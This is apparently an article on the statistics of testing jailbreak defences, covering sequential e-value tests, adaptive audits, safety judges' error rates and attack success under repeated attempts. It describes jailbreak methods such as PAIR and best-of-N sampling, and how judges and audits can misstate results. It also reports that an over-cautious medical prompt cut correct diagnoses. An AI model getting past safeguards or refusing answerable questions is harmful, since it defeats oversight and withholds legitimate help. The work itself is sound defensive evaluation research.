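Suppose the defence is useless, and the team runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 requests, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive reaches 8% by the second test and about 14% by the fifth. (Five independent tests would give 23%, but repeated tests on accumulating data share observations, so their false positives tend to occur together.) Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in 1969 for binomial, normal and exponential data. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, 37.6% of studies produced false positives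 when the data were tested 100 times. If the team keeps collecting data and testing forever, it is certain to get a significant result eventually.

### Looks planned in advance

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because they have to check during a trial whether a drug is harming patients. In a *group-sequential* design, the team fixes the number and spacing of the looks before it starts. It then sets stricter thresholds, so that the chance of a false positive at any of the looks is 5% in total. These are two classic sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks:

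| Requests so far | Pocock threshold for p | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 80 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early, while O'Brien and Fleming's allow an early stop only if the effect is enormous but leave the final threshold close to 0.05. Both require a larger maximum sample. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on a model like B, the team would have to plan for about 390 requests with Pocock's thresholds or 325 with O'Brien and Fleming's, instead of 316, but it could often stop well before the maximum. The thresholds assume roughly normal estimates, which is doubtful at the first look, with only 20 requests.

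*Alpha spending* doesn't require looks at fixed intervals. The team decides in advance how much of its 5% false-positive allowance it may use by the time each share of the planned data is in. On a straight-line schedule, it may use one percentage point by the first 20 of 100 requests, so the threshold at that look is 0.01. If the next look comes at 40 requests, the team may use another point on studies that first reach significance at that look. The threshold is then about 0.013, because some of the studies that would pass it have already stopped. If the next look came at 50 requests instead, the team would have 1.5 points to use and the threshold would be higher.

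The schedule still has to fix the total amount of data, and the team can't decide when to check the results based on what it has seen so far. A team that reaches 100 requests with a p-value of 0.06 has used up its 5% allowance for false positives and can't add another 50 requests. Such a schedule suits a trial with a protocol and a budget better than a safety test, since nobody knows how many times the test will be updated or when.

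### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the balance of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no advantage if the hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of holding at least 20 units, because a higher chance would push the expected balance above 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 is therefore a valid test at the 5% level. For a general error limit α, the threshold is 1/α.

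An *e-process* is the running balance over a series of bets. *Ville's inequality* states that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the balance *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the gambler leaves on reaching 20, the expected final balance is still at most 1, because no rule for when to leave can make a fair game profitable. The chance of leaving with 20 is therefore at most 1/20. The argument does not depend on the number of looks. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

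Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that any method that is valid at every stopping time, and that no other method improves on, must use a martingale, the mathematical form of a fair game. This holds whether the method reports p-values, intervals or e-values.

For the defence in the running example, the team can take one wording of each request and skip the requests on which the defence makes no difference. If the null hypothesis is true and the defence does not lower the attack success rate, then when it changes the outcome, it helps at most half the time. The team stakes 40% of its balance before each request. The balance is multiplied by 1.4 if the defence stops the attack and by 0.6 if the attack succeeds only with the defence. With a useless defence, these two outcomes are equally likely, so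 the average multiplier is 1.

After 15 helps and 5 harms, in any order, the balance is 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 12.1, which is below 20, but the team can keep adding requests. If the defence helps on the next two changed requests, the balance rises to 12.1 × 1.4² = 23.7, and the team can claim an effect. Adding requests after a disappointing result would have invalidated an ordinary p-value, but 1/23.7 = 0.042 is a p-value that stays valid whenever the team stops.

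This flexibility reduces statistical power. A test planned for exactly 20 changed requests would already have given a one-sided p-value of 0.02 with 15 helps and 5 harms.

### How much to stake

The size of the stake affects how fast the balance grows. The next table is for a team that runs 100 requests, with one wording each, and gets outcomes in exactly the same shares as the running example. The best stake is the share of changed outcomes that are helps minus the share that are harms. The last column shows roughly how many requests it takes, on average, for the balance to reach 20 with that stake.

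| Model | Helps / harms | Balance after 100 requests, 40% stake | Best stake | Requests needed at best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 / 6 | 294 | 63% | 45 |
| B | 11 / 6 | 1.9 | 29% | 400 |
| C | 8 / 6 | 0.69 | 14% | 2,100 |
| D | 7 / 6 | 0.49 | 8% | 7,800 |

On C and D, the team loses money even though the defence helps slightly more often than it harms, because a 40% stake pays off in the long run only if the defence helps in more than 60% of the cases where it changes the outcome. So a balance below 1 is not evidence that a defence fails.

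The team doesn't know the best stake in advance, but it can adjust the stake before each request based on earlier results, as long as it never changes a bet after seeing the outcome. It can also divide its starting money among several stakes and add up the balances, and the game is still fair.

### Why wordings of one request are not separate bets

Each bet has to be fair given everything the team has already seen. If the defence stopped one wording of a request, it will probably stop the next wording too, even if it does nothing on average across requests. Knowing the first result therefore gives the team an unfair advantage when it bets on the second.

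If all five wordings of each request always agree and the team enters them as five bets, each request multiplies the balance by either 1.4⁵ = 5.38 or 0.6⁵ = 0.08. With a useless defence, these multipliers average 2.73 instead of 1, so the balance grows on average with every request. Two lucky requests in a row take the balance to 28.9, which happens 25% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to use one wording per request. The team can also keep all five and place a single bet on their average score, counting +1 for each wording where the defence helps, −1 where it harms and 0 where the outcome is unchanged. If four wordings help and one is unchanged, the average is 0.8, and a 40% stake multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32. Either way, the team must draw the requests in random order. If all the cyberattack requests came first and the defence worked well only on those, the team would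 tend to win its early bets even if the average effect over the whole set were zero.

### Intervals that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each point in the study, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which the analyst runs a separate betting game against every possible value of the quantity and keeps the values against which the balance has not reached 20.

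For independent normal data with a variance of 1, Ramdas and colleagues give this interval after t observations:

average ± √[(1 + 1/t) · ln((t + 1)/α²) / t]

At 100 observations, this interval is 1.67 times as wide as the ordinary 95% interval, and at 10,000 it is about twice as wide. Applying it roughly to the clustered standard errors in the running example widens model A's interval from [−28.0, −12.0] to [−33.4, −6.6] points. B's interval becomes [−15.4, +5.4]. The team could also have published A's interval at every earlier look without losing the guarantee.

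The confidence sequence matters most when a team stops early. A study that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough tends to stop on a lucky run, so its point estimate exaggerates the effect. The confidence sequence still covers the true effect, so the team should report it along with the balance.

Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions from a fixed set, so that the interval for a new model would narrow faster. The interval stays valid even if those results predict the new model's answers poorly. But on some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than their adaptive rules. A rule that rarely selects some questions has to give their answers a large weight, which means the bets used to build the interval must stay small.

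### Auditing with a moving target

Red teams look at results early and also choose each new test based on the last result, so their success rate does not estimate the system's average performance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what can be concluded from such a search.

They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs, making up at least a set share of all inputs, on which performance falls below a threshold. They then test two null hypotheses:

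- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will home in on failing subgroups within a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor bets on each answer. If the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor suspects that the model gets only 60% right in some subgroup, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's balance by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If no failure mode exists, the balance isn't expected to grow, whichever subgroups the auditor picks. In more complex versions, the auditor estimates the failure rate as answers come in, or splits the money among bets that start at different times in case the weakness takes time to find.

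Zhou and colleagues prove that an audit can't meaningfully pass before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failure on the last try. From observation m onwards, the auditor keeps a second balance by betting that performance is *above* the threshold. The audit ends when either balance reaches 20. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because their null hypotheses can't both be true.

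Passing this audit rules out all failure modes in the system only if the auditor is guaranteed to converge on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Even then, it does so only in the limit of an unbounded budget. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness when the auditor is weak.

Their first experiment used 448 science questions from the GPQA benchmark to simulate auditing a model that did badly on chemistry, with 100 runs per setting and up to 250 observations per run. Auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across known subgroups, often passed the flawed model. Those passes were statistically correct for those audits, but a reader could easily take them as proof of robustness. Adaptive auditors found the weakness far more often.

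In the second experiment, a language model extracted 28 categories of facts about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

Zhou and colleagues report that their tests can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. In the simulation, rejections after 15 to 25 observations came from an auditor that knew in advance where the failure was, so a team that has to search for the failure shouldn't rely on 20 as an estimate of how many observations it will need. Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, and both set the smallest subgroup of interest at 5% of all inputs. An attacker can concentrate on a much rarer kind of request, and lowering the 5% limit would require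 more observations.

### Leaderboards that update

A leaderboard raises the same problem for many models at once, because readers check it after every update. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten open models repeatedly on four benchmarks. On the GSM8K math problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases, always because three closely matched models changed places.

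One method runs an e-process for each direction of each pair of models, and certifies that one model is better than another once the evidence passes a threshold corrected for multiple comparisons. The chance that it ever certifies even one false advantage, across all pairs and runs, is at most 5%. It groups answers that depend on each other, such as the turns of one conversation, into a single block.

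The team must stake money on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. Two models can be equally good on average while each is better at different questions. Two of the ten models, Gemma-4-E4B and MiMo-7B, were almost tied on GSM8K but had different strengths like this. A gambler who staked more on the questions that favour Gemma would make money even if the models were exactly tied. Gao and colleagues prove that, in their construction, any division of the stakes other than the proportional one can give the gambler such an advantage.

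In simulations with ten models and 100 questions, their method kept the error rate below 5%. Holm-corrected t-tests, the approach used in the *evalci* library, went well above 5% under repeated checking. An existing anytime-valid method designed for independent questions also went well above 5% when models had different strengths or when answers within a block were correlated, so anytime-valid methods still need to account for clusters.

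On GSM8K, the method certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs (26,380 queries). The closest competitor with the same guarantee needed six runs (79,140 queries). Some of the certified differences are tiny. Granite-4.1-8B led Phi-4 by 0.7 points, and that lead disappeared from the graph when the team required an advantage of at least 1 point.

A safeguard team could use the method to compare a model with and without the defence, entering the two versions as competitors. But the guarantee covers only the fixed list of requests and the fixed testing procedure, no matter how many runs the team adds. The runs must also be independent, which different random seeds don't ensure if the provider caches answers.

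### One average or many categories

Safety benchmarks usually divide requests into categories, so a team has to decide whether to make a valid claim about each category or only about the average. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that this decision can matter far more than how the team allocates its prompts.

Hait replayed a public dataset in which 15 models answer exam questions in 57 subjects under 100 prompt templates. He compared the two best models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and counted how many prompts each design needed to establish which model was better. He weighted the subjects in three ways: equally, by number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics.

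| Claim | Median prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One model is better on one weighted average (one-sided) | 185 to 205 |
| The same model is better under all three weightings | 285 |
| Intervals for the difference under all three weightings | 445 |
| Intervals for all 57 subjects, combined into one average | 23,985 to 30,385 |

Hait checked the results every 10 prompts for the first three rows and every 100 for the last. On the last row's schedule, with a two-sided interval, the pooled design needed a median of 305 prompts. Among the designs with separate subjects, clever allocation reduced the number of prompts needed by 6% to 27%. Dropping the separate intervals reduced it by about 99%.

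Separate intervals need more data because each must meet a stricter error limit and their widths add up. In an idealised case with J equal categories, Hait shows that the combined interval is at least √J times as wide, and offsetting that takes about J times as much data. With ten equal categories, that is at least ten times the data.

The 99% saving comes partly from comparison with a weak baseline. Hait describes the 57-interval design as deliberately conservative for a claim about one average, and he did not test a sharper method that also samples by category. He also chose the pair of models after seeing the full results, and left open how to handle dependence within subjects, a problem for any test that uses several wordings per request. Still, a safeguard team that needs only an overall effect should fix the category weights in advance and run one e-process on the weighted average.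 A developer who will promise that a defence works against requests about weapons needs a separate guarantee for that category, and should set aside resources for it.

### Combining e-values across models

The average of several e-values is an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The average of several p-values is not generally a p-value. After 100 requests, the four balances in the running example average 74, which is above 20, so the team can claim that the defence works on at least one model. The claim is valid even though all four models received the same requests. Multiplying the balances would require the models' results to be independent, or each bet to be fair given the others.

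To decide *which* models, the team can use a version of Holm's correction for e-values. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, build it from a general principle called closed testing. The team claims an effect on model A only if the average e-value is at least 20 in every group of models that contains A. There is a shortcut, which Gao and colleagues also use:

1. Start with a threshold of 20.
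2. For every model with a balance below 20, add the amount by which it falls short.
3. Claim an effect on each model whose balance reaches the new threshold.

B, C and D fall short by 18.1, 19.3 and 19.5, so the threshold for Model A is 76.9, which it passes with 294. A Bonferroni correction would have required 80. The threshold here is slightly lower because the values for B, C and D are above zero.

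The family stays at four tests however often the team updates the data, because each e-process remains valid under repeated looks. Three reruns therefore don't turn four tests into sixteen, as long as each rerun adds new evidence about the same four null hypotheses. Hartog and Lei also show that a claim can rest on a past peak. If A passed the corrected threshold in March, the error guarantee still covers the claim in June, even if A's balance has fallen since. However, the team must compute each threshold from balances on the same date. Under the general guarantee, it can't combine A's peak balance with B's peak balance from a different date.

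### What the flexibility costs

E-values are usually a poor choice for a team that will analyse its data only once. Hartog and Lei concede that with a fixed sample size the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values, and that better ways of combining e-values generally don't make up for the lost power. On a model like B, a one-sided test planned for 414 requests, with one wording each, has an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect. The betting test would detect it within the same 414 requests about 60% of the time, even with the best stake. A group-sequential design is generally better for a team that can plan five looks at the data. The case for e-values is strongest when testing has no natural end, as with a public leaderboard or a safeguard that the developer monitors after release.

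A team also has to set and record its stakes, blocks and weights before each new batch. If it tries several betting rules on finished data and reports the one that reached 20, it has the same problem as a team that tries several judges. The method also does not correct for earlier searches. Hait recommends fresh data for confirmation if the team has already tuned its models, outcomes or stopping rule on the results.

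Above all, the null hypothesis must stay the same. The team may add requests drawn in the same way, change its stake, pause for months or stop at any time. It may not carry its balance into a test with a different attack or a new version of the model, because the old bets were against a different null hypothesis. It also may not settle old bets again with a new judge, because it placed them on the old judge's verdicts.

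## The case for settling measurement before significance

A betting test settles each bet by a judge's verdict, and the other methods described so far also take the judged success rates as given. On a more sceptical view, many of these rates cannot be compared, and a narrow interval around their difference gives false confidence. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not correct measurement errors.

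### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two estimands must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each success rate must be a sound measurement of its estimand (*measurement validity*). They explain conceptual coherence with a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. More patients survive two years than three, so the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing, and a significance test would not reveal the problem.

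The comparison between Generation Exploitation, with 392 answers per request, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with one, fails this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring Greedy Coordinate Gradient by its best result from 392 of the 500 prompts it builds during its search. They also tested the original study's claim that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly higher, enough to make at least one success in 49 tries noticeably more likely.

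Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of invalid measurement is a set of 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study. Between 31% and 52% of these prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two would not. A defence tested on such prompts would get credit for blocking legitimate questions.

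A paired test of a defence meets the first condition more easily than a comparison between papers, because both runs use the same requests, attack and number of tries. The team still has to say what the attacker knows. If it tunes the attack on the undefended model and reuses the same prompts on the defended one, the measured effect applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

### Noise from the prompts to the judge

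Beyer and colleagues argue that noise enters at every stage of a safety evaluation. Besides the small prompt sets discussed earlier, they blame details of the attack software that papers seldom report. Mishandling an invisible whitespace token cut one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 28%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack succeeded in 71% to 85% of cases across setups that a careful researcher might choose, and in 47% without a system prompt. These differences largely cancel if a team measures the defended and undefended rates with the same setup, but not if it takes the undefended rate from another paper.

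An attack can also be a poor test of a particular defence. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". R2D2, a defence trained against one such attack, holds up fairly well against others that target the same phrases but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request.

Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on 5.3 million answers. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, although the models compared all derive from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand.

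Their paper also includes arguments against its own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so small prompt sets keep research practical, and 50 prompts can be enough to show a large effect. Language is ambiguous, so a fully objective judge may be unattainable, and researchers keep improving existing ones. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics were widely criticised.

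The point about large effects is the strongest of these. Model A's 20-point reduction can survive a good deal of measurement error, but the 1- to 5-point reductions on the other three models may not. Progress across a field does not make any particular estimate reliable, though.

### How judge errors change an effect

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. Its false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. (This rate concerns single answers, unlike the false positives of a significance test.) The judge labels as harmful most of the truly harmful answers plus some of the safe ones, so:

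measured rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the defence, the false positive rate cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other. The measured effect is then the true effect multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, J is 0.8. True rates of 40% and 20% are measured as 42% and 26%, so an effect of −20 points becomes −16. Equal error rates therefore make a working defence look weaker, but they do not create an effect where there is none.

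Judge errors that differ between runs can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the true success rate is 30% in both runs, so the defence does nothing. If the judge's sensitivity is the same in both runs but its false positive rate is 10% without the defence and 5% with it, errors on the 70% of answers that are safe add 7 points to the measured success rate without the defence and 3.5 points with it. The defence then appears to lower attack success by 3.5 points. With 1,000 requests, the clustered standard error on a model like B would be about 1 point, so the team would report this false effect with a p-value of about 0.0005.

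A judge can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true success rate and still produce different measured rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge's sensitivity is 76% and its false positive rate 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

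A defence can change the judge's error rates because it changes the answers being judged. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges produce more false positives on models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. This would make the defence look weaker than it is. A defence that replaces rambling answers with short, standard refusals could have the opposite effect, because such refusals are easy to recognise.

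### How much judges differ in practice

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the surface wording, while keeping the same structure and role description, moved that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

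GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, so the wording also changes the differences between models. By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek's rate was 10.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one version and 32.3 points higher under another. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every version, but the order of the models in the middle often changed. Most of the sensitivity came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, so rates might be much more stable on a prompt set without copyright requests. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which instructions were most accurate.

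*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tests six judges against human labels on 400 answers from one dataset and 330 from another, which is harder because it excludes refusals. JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each, agreed most often with the human labels on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT's judge came second.

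The weakest results on the harder set show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate there, but only 64.7% of the answers that it labelled successful jailbreaks were successful according to people. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Youden's J | A true effect of −20 points is measured as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
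| JADES | 92% | 4% | 0.88 | −17.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 12% | 0.64 | −12.7 |

The last column assumes equal errors in both runs. Tests that include easy refusals would probably have fewer false positives. JADES's developers also created the first dataset, but JADES ranked first on the second dataset too, which a competing judge's developers had built.

The choice of judge can change which attack ranks as strongest. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested their eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. Translation into rare languages ranked first under the refusal-phrase judge and a trained classifier, but last under the language model that rates specificity. Much of the gap comes from answers that only translated the request back into English, which contain no refusal but give no useful help. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers were like this.

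No judge was always the strictest. The classifier labeled none of the science-fiction template's 150 cases as successes, while the language model labeled 56. The language model also wrote the prompts for the attack it rated most successful. It put that attack's success rate at 52.7%, while the classifier put it at 6.7%. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this overlap. They did not repeat the full experiment or validate the language model as a judge, and they make no claims of statistical significance.

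### A safety gain that depends on the judge

These studies all compare models or attacks, but *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested an intervention, using the same paired design as a defence test. Four models each answered 300 medical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that told them to list missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis when the evidence was insufficient. The outcome was the share of unsafely overconfident answers.

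| Judge | Reduction in unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, the planned judge | 24.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 points |

The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 21.8 to 27.7 points, so the second judge's estimate lies far outside it. Of 3,534 answers, the planned judge labelled 1,147 unsafe that the second judge labelled safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The disagreement was large for Gemini 3.5 Flash and small for Grok 4.3. In an exploratory test with contradictory evidence, the new prompt appeared to make Gemini less safe according to one judge and safer according to the other.

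Three doctors then rated answers without knowing the prompt or the judges' verdicts. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers, the planned judge flagged all 6 that the doctors' majority rated unsafe, but its specificity was 55%. In another sample, balanced across models and prompts, the doctors' majority rated 6.7% of answers unsafe, while the judge flagged 44%. If the true rate is near 6.7%, the real reduction must be much smaller than 24.7 points.

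The prompt did change the models' behaviour. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's section headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the unsafe rate was 79.8%, against 22.9% with the cautious instructions on the same questions. The headings alone therefore do not explain the lower unsafe rate. On questions with enough information to answer, however, the cautious instructions reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, according to a single judge whose scores doctors had not checked.

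### How the number of attempts changes an effect

Even with a perfect judge, the effect of a defence depends on the number of attempts, as noted earlier. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on how the defence works. Take two defences that each lower the success rate from 40% to 20% at one attempt. The first blocks every attempt on half of the requests and does nothing on the rest. The second halves the chance of success on every request. If every request starts with a 40% chance per attempt, and attempts are independent, the effects diverge:

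| Attempts per request | No defence | Blocks half of the requests | Halves every chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 89% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first defence's effect grows from −20 to −50 points, while the second's disappears. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish them.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so success rises more slowly than this calculation suggests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the attack has still not broken is then roughly:

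unbroken share ≈ c × N^(−α)

Both c and α depend on the distribution. A small α means many requests have a chance close to zero, so more attempts break them slowly. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. (Both figures are from the abstract; the introduction gives the first as 1.25.) The formula implies that every request will break after enough attempts, so it could underrate a defence that blocks some requests completely.

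The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack based on random changes to the text was initially less successful than a more sophisticated one but was more successful by 15 attempts. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the science-fiction template on 32%. When both were limited to five answers, the template reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

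More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe answers 39.5% of the time. Its specificity then falls from 99% per answer to 60.5% per request, so even with perfect sensitivity, a true effect of −20 points would be measured as −12.1. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times, the attack success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. An informal manual check suggested about 42%.

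A team should report the effect at several numbers of attempts and check the judge on the same best-of-many selection that the test uses.

### Correcting for the judge

Statisticians can reply that judge error is one more quantity to estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. People label a sample of answers, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate then gives:

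corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The interval has to include uncertainty about the judge as well as about the test. With p for the measured rate from n answers, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity estimated from m₁ harmful answers and q₀ for specificity estimated from m₀ safe ones, the variance is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

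When attacks rarely succeed, θ is small and errors on safe answers matter most, so most of the labelling should go to safe answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that with a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90% and a measured rate of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the test is unlimited in size.

The next table shows the correction applied to model A, assuming the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Each labelled sample has 100 harmful and 100 safe answers, treated as independent.

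| Treatment of judge error | Effect (points) | Standard error | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 4.10 | −28.0 to −12.0 |
| Known, equal in both runs | −25 | 5.13 | −35.0 to −15.0 |
| Estimated from one shared sample | −25 | 5.29 | −35.4 to −14.6 |
| Estimated from a separate sample for each run | −25 | 6.69 | −38.1 to −11.9 |

If the measurement errors are known and are equal with and without the defence, correcting for them increases the effect and its standard error by the same factor, so the p-value does not change. Pairing the runs has already cancelled the constant part of the error. When the errors are equal, a raw comparison is therefore a valid test of whether the defence does anything, but it underestimates the size of the effect.

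### Where the correction fails

Using one labelled sample for both runs works only if the judge makes the same errors in each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where it didn't, in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

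| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction from one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Same correction, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the answer worse, and its interval firmly supports the wrong model. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the judge's errors on the two models. PPI++ starts from the average human label and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts, giving them little weight if the judge is poor. Here it got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still missed the true value.

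Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero does not prove that the models can safely share a correction. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction gave −8.9 points (−15.6 to −3.0) when the true difference was +0.3. In a defence test, the defended and undefended runs take the place of the two models. In the earlier example of a useless defence, a shared correction using the average false positive rate of 7.5% and a sensitivity of 90% would enlarge the false effect from 3.5 to 4.2 points.

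The clinical study shows a similar failure. Applying the doctors' estimates of the judge's sensitivity (100%) and specificity (55%) to both prompts gives an estimated true unsafe rate of 8% with the standard prompt and −37% with the cautious one. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge's error rates in the doctors' sample cannot hold for the cautious answers in the main test. The doctors' sample deliberately included answers from models that had been told to commit to an answer.

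Checking that a judge's error rates are equal across runs takes more labels than most teams collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 5%, a team would need to label about 430 safe answers from each run. With the 100 answers that Beyer and colleagues suggest, a team would catch a judge that fails badly on a new defence, but could easily miss the difference that produced the 3.5-point effect.

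Human labels also have errors of their own. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings from one of the samples because that doctor had called 87.8% of its answers unsafe, after 5.8% in another sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. Nor can labels settle what counts as harm. A judge that looks for any answer other than a refusal and one that looks for useful instructions have different estimands, and a correction only brings a judge closer to the definition that the human raters used. The team has to choose that definition before it collects labels. (Changing the judge after publication raises further questions about whether the earlier evidence still counts.)

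A paired test can make do with fewer human labels. On model A, the judge's verdict changed between runs on 160 of the 500 prompts. People who don't know which run an answer came from could label both answers for all 160 prompts and for a random sample of the other 340. The team would then weight the sample to represent all 340. The resulting estimate does not depend on the judge making equal errors in the two runs, because the team would use the judge's verdicts only to choose which prompts to label in full and which to sample.

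## What can be claimed when one of several models carries the result

A team that trusts its judge still has to summarise several results in one sentence. In the running example, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 20 points on model A and by 5, 2 and 1 points on the other three models. "The defence works" could mean at least four different things here, and the data support two of them.

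| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The defence works on at least one of the four models | Holm's correction | Supported (p = 0.000004, for A) |
| It works on at least two of the four | Partial conjunction test | Not supported (p = 0.34) |
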